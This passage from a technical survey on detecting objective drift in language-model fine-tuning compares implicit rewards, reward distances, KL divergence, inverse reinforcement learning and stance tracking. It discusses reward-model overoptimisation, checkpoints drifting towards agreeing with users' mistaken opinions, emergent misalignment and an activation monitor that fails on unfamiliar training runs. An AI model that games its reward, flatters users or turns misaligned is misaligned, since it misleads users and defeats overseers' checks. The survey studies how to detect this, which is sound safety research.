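| Sum | γ²E[Φ(s′A)] − γE[Φ(sA)] + a constant | γ²(E[Φ(s′A)] − E[Φ(sAA′)]) |

Neither sum is zero in general. The remainder in DARD is the effect of the chosen token on the potential of the text one random token later, so it is largest at the tokens that matter most to the rest of the answer.

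This doesn't contradict the proofs that both forms remove shaping, because those proofs assume the potential is evaluated at whichever next state the formula supplies, even an impossible one. The two ways of writing the shaping differ only on impossible steps, so their difference is a redistribution, which neither EPIC nor DARD removes.

Value-adjusted levelling (VAL), the canonical form used for STARC distances, does remove the shaping. On text it is

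c(R)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γV(sa) − V(s)

where V is the fixed policy's expected return, as before. The theorems that Skalse and colleagues prove assume that γ is below 1, but shaping also cancels at γ = 1 as long as every text ends and the potential is zero for finished texts.

A two-token text shows the difference. The first token is X or Y. After X, a good second token earns 2 and a bad one earns 0. After Y, either token earns 1. The reference model gives both tokens equal probability at each choice. Two checkpoints are optimal for this reward, one with β = 1 and the other with β = 4, so they share an objective and differ only in how strongly they pursue it.

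| Step | Implicit reward, β = 1 | Implicit reward, β = 4 | Both after VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Y | −0.24 | −0.06 | 0 |
| X, then good | 0.57 | 0.88 | 1 |
| X, then bad | −1.43 | −1.12 | −1 |
| Y, then either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weight on all six steps, the Pearson distance between the two implicit rewards is 0.13 without canonicalisation, 0.06 with EPIC's and 0 with VAL. DARD also gives 0, but only because the text is so short that the potentials DARD leaves over all belong to finished texts. If an earlier token decides between this text and one that always earns 1, the DARD distance is about 0.04, while VAL still gives 0. These errors are small, but the distance between two neighbouring checkpoints may not be much larger.

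VAL has a convenient form if the fixed policy is the reference model. *From r to Q* notes that the average of β log(π/π_ref) over tokens sampled from the reference model is −β KL(π_ref‖π). V(s) is therefore −β times the expected total KL divergence over the reference model's completion of text s. Researchers could estimate it by sampling several completions from the reference model, adding up the divergence at each token, and averaging the totals. This avoids training a value network, and the completions are ordinary text.

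Treating each whole answer as one action is simpler still. Generation then ends after one step, so shaping can only add the same number to every answer to a given prompt. Subtracting the average reward for each prompt removes that number. This loses detail about individual tokens but avoids estimating V at each one.

The subtraction is also necessary because implicit rewards tend to fall during training even when nothing is wrong. In a DPO run shown in *From r to Q*, the implicit rewards of both the preferred and the rejected answers fell while the gap between them widened. Because the reference model was trained on the preferred answers, the relation with KL divergence means that their average implicit reward had to fall as the model moved away from the reference.

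### What the distance adds to KL divergence

Anyone who can compute implicit rewards can also compute the KL divergence between two checkpoints, which is simpler and already widely used. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities have changed, while a reward distance measures whether the preferences behind them have changed direction.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. Checkpoints A, B and C are each optimal for the reward and β shown. The KL divergence from A is in nats (natural logarithms) and averages over the later checkpoint's answers. The distance is the Pearson distance between implicit rewards, weighting the three answers equally.

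| Checkpoint | Reward | β | Probabilities | KL divergence from A | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, −1 | 2 | 51%, 31%, 19% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1, 0, −1 | 1 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.060 | 0 |
| C | 0, 1, −1 | 4 | 33%, 42%, 25% | 0.066 | 0.5 |

B and C are almost equally far from A in KL divergence. Averaging over A's answers instead gives 0.067 and 0.069, which are even closer together. The reward distance shows that B has the same preferences as A but puts more probability on the answers it prefers, while C's most probable answer is different from A's.

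One weakness of the distance, which KL divergence doesn't share, is that rescaling magnifies faint preferences, as with STARC. If A's β were 100 and C's were 200, the KL divergence between them would be only about 0.000025, but their distance would still be 0.5. It makes sense to report both numbers and to ignore a large distance when the divergence is close to zero.

The choice of reference model also changes what the distance measures. With the uniform reference, the distance between B and C is 0.5, which reflects the difference in what the two checkpoints prefer. With A as the reference, the distance reflects the difference in how their preferences have changed since A. It is 0.97, because B has moved towards the first answer and C has moved away from it. Neither checkpoint under comparison can be the reference, because its own implicit reward would then be zero everywhere. The correlation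 of that reward with any other is undefined, and its halved STARC distance to any checkpoint with a non-zero canonical reward is 0.5, however little that checkpoint has moved. Measuring drift from an early checkpoint therefore requires a still earlier model, such as the base model, as the reference.

The distance ignores the sharpening caused by a lower β, which makes the model favour whole answers with a high reward more strongly. Lowering the temperature at each token does affect the distance, because it makes the model pick its most likely next token more often, regardless of what that token leads to. In the two-token example, cutting the temperature of the β = 4 checkpoint to a quarter puts it about 0.08 from the original checkpoint, even after VAL.

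KL divergence also has supporting evidence that reward distances lack. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, science questions or tool use, with dozens of settings for both SFT and reinforcement learning. They tested each model for forgetting on six benchmarks of abilities such as general knowledge and coding. The KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the new task, predicted how far scores on these benchmarks fell. A quadratic curve in the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation.

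The relationship was tighter in a small network that learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and could forget how to recognise clothing. There the curve accounted for 96% of the variation, and models trained by SFT and by reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. The models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less because they moved less. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT with the correct labels that required the smallest possible move, the model forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

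Forgetting is a loss of ability, though, and a model's objective can change while all its benchmark scores stay the same. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test whether KL divergence predicts changes in objective. A reward distance would be worth the extra work only if it predicted some change in behaviour among checkpoints with similar KL divergence. Checkpoints like B and C would be good for testing this.

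### Every policy has an implicit reward

*From r to Q* proves that, under mild assumptions, any language model is optimal for some token-level reward. This is useful for deriving DPO but a problem for detecting drift. Since every set of token probabilities corresponds to a reward, finding that reward gives no evidence about whether the model is pursuing an objective. The implicit reward contains as much detail as the probabilities, so the distance between two checkpoints' implicit rewards only describes the change in policy in different units.

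As a result, new competence can look like a new objective. Suppose an early checkpoint, asked for 17 × 24, answers 398 with probability 50%, 418 with probability 30% and the correct 408 with probability 20%. A later checkpoint answers 408 with probability 90% and each wrong answer with probability 5%. With a uniform reference, the early checkpoint's implicit reward is highest for 398, a wrong answer. The distance between the two checkpoints is 0.96, close to the maximum, although a more natural description is that the objective was correct multiplication throughout and the later checkpoint is better at it.

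The derivation treats every departure from the reference model as a preference, so it cannot represent a model whose reward favors the right answer but which fails to find it. Neither VAL nor a better estimate of the reward fixes this. Distinguishing preferences from mistakes would require an assumption from outside the model's probabilities about which mistakes are likely.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the implicit reward reflects more than what a model can generate. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with DPO's loss to prefer Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find. On new networks, the implicit reward ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, but the model never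 generated a correct route.

This is possible because the implicit reward depends on the ratio of the checkpoint's probability to the reference model's. A correct route that becomes ten times as likely as it was under the reference model earns a high reward, even if its probability only rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred million. An implicit reward can therefore reveal a preference too weak to appear in the model's outputs, which could help catch drift early. But the training had also taught the model the skill of recognising correct routes, and a reward distance would record that skill as a change in what the model values.

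The most promising way to limit the objection is to compare pairs of answers that the model can easily write, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion and politely disagreeing. A change in the implicit reward is then less likely to come from arithmetic or recall. However, the distance would cover only those choices, and a model could still change its answer because it had learned that the opinion was mistaken. Multiple-choice questions with known answers would be a poor basis for the comparison, because fine-tuning is supposed to improve performance on them.

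### How implicit rewards generalise

An objective should also be stable across wordings. If a model's objective has shifted towards agreeing with people, its implicit reward should favour both "Yes, I agree" and "I share that view". Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward may instead favour one wording and disfavour the other.

The researchers compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which add one layer to a language model to output a score. Both kinds were trained from the same language models with the same data and loss. In a controlled test, the training prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that agreed, which they marked as preferred, and four that disagreed. After training, both kinds of reward ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked them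 perfectly, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time, which means they almost always ranked the disagreeing answers higher.

The reversal happens because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that would fit in the same place, often including its synonyms. Razin and colleagues derive this for a simplified case in which training leaves the model's internal representations unchanged. An explicit reward model scores the representation of the whole answer, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward also depends on whether the exact tokens match, and a near-synonym in a similar context can push it in the wrong direction.

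The results on larger datasets were milder and more mixed. The table shows how often each kind of reward ranked the better answer first, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat examples | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
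| Maths | New maths examples | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Maths answers in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did worse than explicit reward models whenever the wording changed but the meaning stayed similar, and they fell to chance on the second maths test. They did better than explicit models when both were trained on chat and tested on maths and code. Razin and colleagues measured rankings, not distances, and all their models learned from preference pairs, so SFT and RLVR checkpoints may behave differently.

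For drift tracking, this makes the wording of the test answers part of the coverage distribution. One checkpoint might have learned to agree only in its training phrases, and another to agree in any words. Their implicit rewards could be close on the training phrases and nearly opposite on paraphrases. Researchers could write each answer in many ways and average the implicit reward over them before computing any distance. If the average changes much with a new set of paraphrases, the reward reflects the model's phrasing more than its objective.

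## Rewards held in a separate model

A separate reward model can score any text, and a reward distance needs only those scores. Some fine-tuning runs produce several reward models, because developers who train on human preferences in rounds usually retrain the reward model between rounds. For a checkpoint without one, researchers can fit a reward model to its outputs with inverse reinforcement learning. The distance is easy to compute in both cases. But the developers' reward models represent the training signal, which may differ from the objective the checkpoint learned, and the accuracy of a fitted model depends on the inference used to produce it.

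### Reward models retrained between rounds

If a language model trains for long enough against a fixed reward model, its scores keep rising while its answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. A common remedy is to collect new preferences on the latest model's answers, retrain the reward model, and train the language model again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulates four rounds of this process.

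A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human labellers. In each round, a 410-million-parameter language model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. A new 70-million-parameter reward model, always starting from the same weights, learned from those choices. The language model then trained for 6,000 steps on the new reward model's scores. Nearly every configuration ran with eight random seeds.

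In the first round, the average gold score fell below zero once the language model had moved about 200 nats of KL divergence from the SFT checkpoint. By the fourth round, models that restarted from that checkpoint still scored above zero at even larger divergences. The small reward models also came to agree more closely with the gold model on the language model's answers. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. The best method trained each reward model on the preferences from every round so far and restarted the language model each time.

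Wolf and colleagues also measured how far each reward model was from the gold model, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) rather than EPIC, DARD or STARC. They rescaled both sets of scores to mean 0 and variance 1, then compared the two distributions. The MMD ignores which answer received which score. If one reward model gives four answers the scores 2, 1, −1 and −2, and another gives them −2, −1, 1 and 2, the MMD is 0 because the distributions are identical, but the Pearson distance is 1. In the final round, reward models trained only on the newest preferences had a consistently low MMD, yet the language model did better with reward models trained on all the preferences.

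A Pearson distance would be simple to compute here, after subtracting each reward model's average score for each prompt. The subtraction matters because the reward models are trained on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so each prompt's average score is arbitrary. With four answers to each of the study's 2,000 test instructions, comparing the reward models from all four rounds would take 32,000 evaluations of a small network. Comparing reward models from the same round but different seeds would give the noise floor.

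The answers used to compare reward models should include some from the latest language model. In every round, the MMD rose again as the language model moved far from the SFT checkpoint, so two reward models that score early answers similarly may score later ones differently.

Such a distance would track the training signal, which can differ from what the language model learns, as two of the configurations show. Both trained the reward model on an equal sample of preferences from every round, but one restarted the language model from the SFT checkpoint each time and the other continued from the previous round's model. This difference first takes effect when the language model trains in the second round. Both configurations therefore produced their first two reward models by the same procedure, and the distance between their reward models in each of those rounds should be at the noise floor.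 Yet the restarted language model improved in every round, while the continued one overoptimised again in the second round and had an average gold score no higher than zero in the third and fourth.

The reward models can also change when the intended objective does not. The gold model stayed the same, so any distance between successive reward models reflects differences in what they had learned about it. Distances between reward models are therefore most useful as a control. If a checkpoint's behaviour changes direction while the reward model has barely changed, the cause is probably something else, such as how the language model generalised.

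### Rewards fitted to a model's outputs

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover the reward used to train language models to be less toxic. They used maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that scores an expert's outputs above other outputs by the widest possible margin. The expert was the model after training on a toxicity reward, and the other outputs came from the model before that training. The recovered reward was a linear layer on top of a frozen language model.

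In a small demonstration, a 70-million-parameter Pythia model completed short sentences with an adjective. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of toxic adjectives from 151 in 500 completions to none. The recovered reward classified completions with a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90. But the researchers had fitted it to toxic outputs from before training and non-toxic outputs from after. Someone searching for unknown drift could not select outputs this way, because they would not know which difference to look for.

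The main experiments used Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters and tested each recovered reward on 250 toxic and 250 non-toxic online comments. In the "good" case, the demonstrations were apparently comments with existing toxicity labels, used in place of a perfectly trained model's outputs. In the "poor" case, they came from models whose training had hardly reduced toxicity. The last column shows how often a model produced toxic text after the researchers trained it on the recovered reward.

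| Model | Case | Non-toxic comments correct | Toxic comments correct | Overall | Toxic outputs after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | Good | 99.2% | 50.0% | 75% | 6.2% |
| 70M | Poor | 100% | 0% | 50% | 16.5% |
| 410M | Good | 74.0% | 95.2% | 85% | 22.3% |
| 410M | Poor | 97.6% | 18.4% | 58% | 23.6% |

The overall figures are calculated from the test results in the paper's appendix. The main text gives higher accuracies for the good cases, 84.15% and 88.52%. Before this training, the smaller model produced toxic text 12.4% of the time and the larger one 23.7%. Training with the original reward reduced these rates to 6.7% and 22.2%. The smaller model therefore did about as well with the good recovered reward as with the original. The larger model barely changed under any reward, so its results are weak evidence.

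Accuracy here means agreement with toxicity labels, but an auditor wants to recover the reward that trained the model. The results look worse by that standard. On the test comments, the good 410M reward agreed with the original reward 72.0% of the time. The poor 70M reward, which called every comment non-toxic, still agreed 64.2% of the time. Joselowitz and colleagues present it as a strength that the recovered rewards sometimes correctly classify comments that the original gets wrong, but each such case is also a failure to copy the original.

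The method returns a reward even when training has hardly changed a model's outputs and there is little to recover. In the poor 70M case, the reward gave toxic and non-toxic comments average scores of about 406 and 407, with a standard deviation of about 1 within each group. Rescaling would magnify these small differences, as it does with implicit rewards, so a checkpoint that had barely moved from the reference model could appear far from its neighbours.

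Many rewards can also fit the same behaviour, a problem called non-identifiability. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the 70M reward after each of 60 training epochs. Eight of these rewards classified comments about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic comments and others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. The researchers welcome this variety because it gives users a choice, but in drift tracking it would be noise. Subtracting each reward's average would remove some of it, because scores of 10 for non-toxic comments and 0 for toxic ones would become the same as scores of 0 and −10. Only differences in how the rewards order or space the comments would then affect the distance, and the researchers didn't measure those.

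### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. Their reward for an output o is θ·φ(o), where φ(o) is a list of numbers that a frozen language model produces for the text and θ is a list of weights. The weights start with a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The researchers then update it using pairs of outputs for the same prompt, o⁺ from the expert and o⁻ from the model before training, and assume that

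P(o⁺ is better than o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αθ·(φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))))

with a fixed α. They split the pairs into five rounds, and each round starts from the distribution that the previous one produced.

With unlimited pairs and no restriction on the reward's form, the best fit would be the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, up to scale and a constant for each prompt. The method therefore gives an auditor who can see only outputs an approximation of the implicit reward, limited to differences that φ can express.

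Bou and colleagues tested seven models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. After training against toxicity, the average inferred reward was higher for the expert's output in 75.2% of pairs for Llama 3.2 1B and 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. After training for helpfulness, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

The 1B model trained on the first-round reward avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". When it was trained on rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the original reward.

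The spread of the distribution can also indicate that scores are unreliable. The team inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested how well different signals separated their outputs from ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, the average inferred reward scored 0.63 to 0.70, and the variance of the inferred reward scored 0.86 to 0.88.

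Bou and colleagues also treat the narrowing of the distribution as evidence that ambiguity about the objective is falling, and suggest that any widening would reveal conflicting data. But their model cannot widen if each round reaches its best fit. The variance σ² of each weight then satisfies

1/σ²(new) = 1/σ²(old) + α²E[Σ p(1 − p)Δ²]

where the sum runs over the pairs, p is the probability that the expert's output is better, Δ is the difference between the two outputs on that feature, and E averages over the new distribution. The added term is never negative. It is largest when p is ½, which is where contradictory pairs push it, so conflicting evidence narrows the distribution too.

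For the 1B model, five rounds of inference reduced the typical weight's standard deviation by only about 16% compared with a single round. The log-determinant, a measure of the distribution's volume, fell from −196 to −897, but that drop is spread across the 2,048 numbers the model uses to represent text. Pairwise accuracy was about the same, at 76.0% for one round and 75.2% for five.

A distribution over rewards would still help track drift, because it shows how much two inferred rewards could differ by chance. Bou and colleagues infer one reward from each expert and its starting model. Researchers could instead fit a distribution to each checkpoint, using the same reference model, prompts and φ throughout. They would draw many rewards from each distribution, then check whether rewards from different checkpoints are further apart than rewards from the same one.

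Suppose θ has two weights, on independent features of equal size, so only its direction matters. If the average directions for two checkpoints are 30 degrees apart, the Pearson distance between them is 0.26. If the draws for each checkpoint have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, 95% of pairs of draws from the same checkpoint are at most 0.12 apart, while 95% of pairs from different checkpoints are between 0.14 and 0.37 apart, so a distance of 0.26 is good evidence that the reward has changed. With a standard deviation of 20 degrees, two draws from the same checkpoint can be 0.46 apart, so the same distance is no evidence of change.

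This accounts only for the uncertainty that the method represents. With enough data, both distributions shrink towards single rewards, and both can be wrong if the model does not choose its outputs the way the method assumes.

### Preferences and ways of choosing

Behaviour depends on what an agent prefers and on how it chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot separate the two. For example, a model that values agreeing with users and chooses well behaves like one that values disagreeing and always chooses the worst option. A model with no preferences and a habit of agreeing also behaves the same way. Skalse and Abate summarise the result by saying that it is impossible to learn both the reward and the way of choosing from one set of data, even with a bias towards the simplest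 joint explanation. Collecting more of the same behaviour doesn't help, so researchers have to assume a way of choosing.

Skalse and Abate use the halved STARC distance to measure how far an inferred reward can be from the true one when a researcher is wrong about how the agent chooses actions. Suppose the researcher assumes that the agent follows rule f, but it actually follows rule g. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to g if, among other conditions, the inferred reward is never more than ε from the true one. For two common choices of f, both of which make better actions exponentially more likely, they prove that f is ε-robust to g only if following g is equivalent to following f with a reward at most ε from the true one.

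An agent's mistakes are harmless to reward inference only if they resemble the behavior of an agent with slightly different preferences. Mistakes caused by poor arithmetic, as in the earlier multiplication example, don't meet this condition.

A wrong β still does no harm, but Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can leave the inferred reward almost as far from the true one as possible. This holds for any rule under which behaviour changes smoothly with reward. Estimating a policy from sampled outputs introduces some error of this kind.

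These are worst-case results, and the simplest examples involve rewards so weak that they barely affect behaviour. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid the worst cases, provided that the true reward isn't ruled out too. Bou and colleagues treat each answer as a single action with no later steps, so a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment cannot distort the inferred reward.

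### Errors that cancel between checkpoints

Comparing two checkpoints gives some protection against bad assumptions, because the same assumptions apply to both. If the checkpoints have identical output probabilities, their inferred rewards are identical apart from noise, however bad the assumptions are. If the output probabilities differ, the effect of a bad assumption depends on the kind of error.

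| Error in the inferred rewards | Effect on the distance |
|---|---|
| Wrong scale, or both rewards reversed | None |
| The same bias added to both | Makes different objectives look more alike |
| Features that cannot express part of the reward | Hides changes in that part |
| Separate sampling or fitting errors | Pushes similar rewards apart |
| Mistakes that only one checkpoint makes | Can look like a change of objective |

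If a researcher wrongly assumed that both checkpoints choose well when both choose badly, each inferred reward would have the wrong sign. The distance between them would still be right, because the correlation between −R₁ and −R₂ is the same as between R₁ and R₂.

A bias shared by two inferred rewards does not cancel, because the distance depends on their correlation rather than their difference. The reference model is one likely source of such bias. If its answers are unusually short, every later checkpoint will appear to favor longer answers. Suppose two checkpoints have unrelated rewards of equal size, and both inferred rewards also include the same length preference, which is twice as large as each reward and unrelated to either. The correlation then rises from 0 to 0.8, and the distance falls from 0.71 to 0.32. This bias causes no false alarm when the objective hasn't changed, but it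 can hide much of a real change.

Changes in competence are the most serious problem, since fine-tuning is supposed to cause them. An assumption about mistakes may do little harm if it fits both checkpoints equally badly, but it won't fit them equally if the early checkpoint makes many mistakes and the later one makes few. Researchers could repeat the inference under several plausible assumptions. If the distance stayed large under all of them, that would be stronger evidence of drift, though Armstrong and Mindermann's argument means that researchers can't use the data alone to choose the assumptions.

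The sampling method can also create differences between checkpoints. Bou and colleagues generated text with a cutoff that discards unlikely tokens. If a token falls just inside the cutoff for one checkpoint and just outside it for the next, a tiny change in probability makes an answer disappear. Sampling without a cutoff avoids this.

### Judging a reward without knowing the true one

*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, AAAI 2026) proposes the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), a way to check an inferred reward without the true one. PPAC requires pairs of recorded runs, one preferred and one rejected. It assumes that a single policy, optimal for the true reward, produced all the preferred runs, and that another single policy produced all the rejected ones.

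PPAC uses the preferred runs to estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a once in state s and following the expert afterwards. It then copies the rejected policy and repeatedly shifts probability towards actions with a high Q. If Q is right, this produces a series of policies that get steadily better under the unknown true reward. PPAC then ranks the same policies by their returns under the reward being tested. Its score is the correlation between this ranking and the order of the series, from −1 to 1.

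Wang and colleagues tested it in DoorKey, a grid in which an agent needs a key to reach a goal, and in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They also estimated each reward's STARC distance from the true one. A good reward should have a high PPAC and a low STARC distance.

| Reward | PPAC, DoorKey | PPAC, HalfCheetah | STARC, DoorKey | STARC, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
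| Shaped copy | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.32 | 0.67 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 0.64 | 0.75 | 1.66 | 0.25 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 0.48 | 0.52 | 1.73 | 0.81 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −0.94 | −0.93 | 1.60 | 1.89 |

PPAC put the rewards in the expected order, but the STARC estimates did not. The STARC estimates for the shaped copies should be 0, so their actual values are further evidence of a high noise floor. PPAC's strongly negative scores for uninformative rewards are odd, because such rewards should not systematically rank policies backwards. In DoorKey, this is probably because a constant reward for every step favours policies that take longer to reach the goal. A constant reward per token would favour long answers in the same way.

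To use PPAC on checkpoints, researchers could treat a checkpoint's answers as preferred and the reference model's as rejected. PPAC would then test whether an inferred reward explains the direction in which the checkpoint moved. But if they assumed the checkpoint was optimal, they would count its mistakes as expert behaviour. Even an optimal policy gives little information about how bad other actions are, which PPAC has to estimate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that too little data can make this estimate unreliable, and that a high score supports a reward only in the situations the recorded runs cover. They did not test PPAC on a language model.

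## Value stances and internal traits measured from checkpoint to checkpoint

Researchers can also track a model through fine-tuning without inferring a reward, either by asking every checkpoint the same questions and classifying the answers or by measuring how the model's internal activations change. One study that used questions found that stances on political and moral issues shifted mostly at the start of supervised fine-tuning. In another study, a monitor of internal activations identified misaligned checkpoints almost perfectly, but it often failed when the training differed from the runs used to calibrate it. Neither method produces a reward function, so EPIC, DARD and STARC can't be applied directly to the results.

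### Stances on contested questions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. The questions come from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for an earlier dataset. Each checkpoint answered every question five times. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral, and the researchers used the probabilities it gave to the three options.

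For a topic T and a stance s, let v_t(T)_s be the average probability of that stance at checkpoint t. Drift magnitude is the change between two checkpoints:

M_s(t, t′) = v_t′(T)_s − v_t(T)_s

Drift time is the fraction of training it takes for the stance to come close to its highest or lowest value:

η_s(t, t′) = η_ext / η_total

Here η_ext is the number of steps before the probability enters the 95% confidence interval of that extreme value, and η_total is the number of steps between t and t′. Bhatia and colleagues use the start and end of a training phase as t and t′, so a stance that rises and then returns to its starting value within one phase has a drift magnitude of zero. Drift time also means little when the change is small, because the starting value may already be inside the interval.

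The team fine-tuned four base models: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. The two training sets were WildChat, with about 256,000 examples from real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, with about 47,000 synthetic instruction-following examples. The table shows how the probability of a neutral answer changed for two of the models.

| Topic | WildChat, Llama 3 3B | WildChat, Qwen3 8B | Alpaca, Llama 3 3B | Alpaca, Qwen3 8B |
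|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | +0.40 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Economic and social policy | +0.66 | +0.61 | +0.14 | +0.16 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | +0.31 | +0.01 | −0.07 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | +0.19 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Racism | +0.14 | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Training on WildChat made all four models more neutral on every topic. Training on Alpaca had smaller effects and changed no stance by more than 0.28. This difference matches the stances in the training data. Among the examples most similar to the test questions, 63% of WildChat's were neutral and 62% of Alpaca's were supportive.

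The drift time for neutrality on WildChat was 0.09 for every topic and model. This is the lowest value the measurement could give, because the first saved checkpoint came after 500 steps, about one eleventh of the way through training. The shift could have taken all 500 steps or only a few.

### What preference training changed

Bhatia and colleagues continued training with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), DPO and SimPO. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning, which they used with a reward model and the usual KL penalty. SimPO resembles DPO but needs no reference model.

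The team reports little or no drift on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference pairs. This is accurate for abortion, where no method changed any stance of the WildChat-trained Llama 3 3B by more than 0.13. But it understates the drift on climate change, where SimPO lowered the probability of a neutral answer by 0.24, nearly cancelling the 0.25 rise from SFT.

The researchers think the changes were small because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets usually take the same stance. To test this, they had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supportive answers as preferred in one condition and the opposing answers as preferred in the other. The table shows how much the probability of the preferred stance on immigration changed.

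| SFT model | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Support | −0.04 | +0.56 | +0.07 |
| | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| Alpaca | Support | +0.07 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| | Oppose | +0.37 | +0.26 | −0.02 |

The Alpaca rows don't list a model because the appendix gives identical drift magnitudes for Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B, presumably due to a copying error.

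DPO could move stances far in either direction. On abortion, it raised the WildChat-trained Llama model's support by 0.84 in one condition and its opposition by 0.90 in the other. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that PPO largely preserves the stances learned in SFT, and they credit the KL penalty. The WildChat results fit that conclusion, but in the Alpaca results, PPO raised opposition by 0.37 on immigration and by 0.54 on economic and social policy when the preferred answers opposed the topic. The finding that SFT sets most stances therefore depends on preference data that provides little signal to change them.

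### Errors from the judge

Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92%. That accuracy is good for a single answer, but a small, consistent error can still create apparent drift. Suppose the judge labels 10% of neutral answers as supportive. If a model goes from 20% neutral and 80% opposed to 90% neutral and 10% opposed, its measured support rises from 2% to 9%, even though it never gave a supportive answer.

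Errors that depend on style are more worrying, because fine-tuning changes style. After training on WildChat, models often began with a disclaimer such as "I don't have personal opinions or beliefs". One Llama 3 8B answer opened this way and then argued that schools should teach children about gender diversity. A judge could reasonably call this answer neutral or supportive. If the judge gives weight to the disclaimer, a model that learns a stock opening will appear to have changed its values.

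The comparison with the base model produced the largest measured changes, but it is also the least even. A base model only continues text, so the researchers added the word "Response:" to its prompts to make it answer. The first shift in SFT therefore partly reflects the model learning to answer questions at all. Giving the base model a few sample answers in a fixed format would make the comparison fairer. Researchers could also test whether the original judge's errors change during training by having a second judge classify the same answers and having people check a sample from each stage.

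### From stances to a reward

Researchers could derive a reward from stances by treating each stance as an action. For a single question, the implicit reward formula would give stance s the value β log(v_t(s)/v_ref(s)), where v_ref comes from a fixed reference model. This assumes that a model chooses stances by the exponential rule behind that formula. The method would also need far more than five answers per question, because when a stance rarely appears, its logarithm depends mostly on the small probability the judge assigns to it by mistake.

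The three checkpoints from the earlier comparison with KL divergence show what the reward would add. Suppose they support, are neutral about, or oppose a proposal with the following probabilities.

| Checkpoint | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Drift magnitude for support | Reward distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 51% | 31% | 19% | – | 0 |
| B | 67% | 24% | 9% | +0.16 | 0 |
| C | 33% | 42% | 25% | −0.18 | 0.5 |

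The two drift magnitudes are about equal, but only C's preferences differ from A's. Without a reward, someone has to tell such cases apart topic by topic. They also can't calculate regret, so they can't tell whether a 0.2 shift on immigration matters more than a 0.2 shift on religion.

### Seven directions in the activations

Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice may recommend dangerous actions in unrelated conversations. Testing every checkpoint for this behaviour takes a lot of work, because the model has to write many answers and a judge has to score them. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) try to detect emergent misalignment from activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads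 a prompt.

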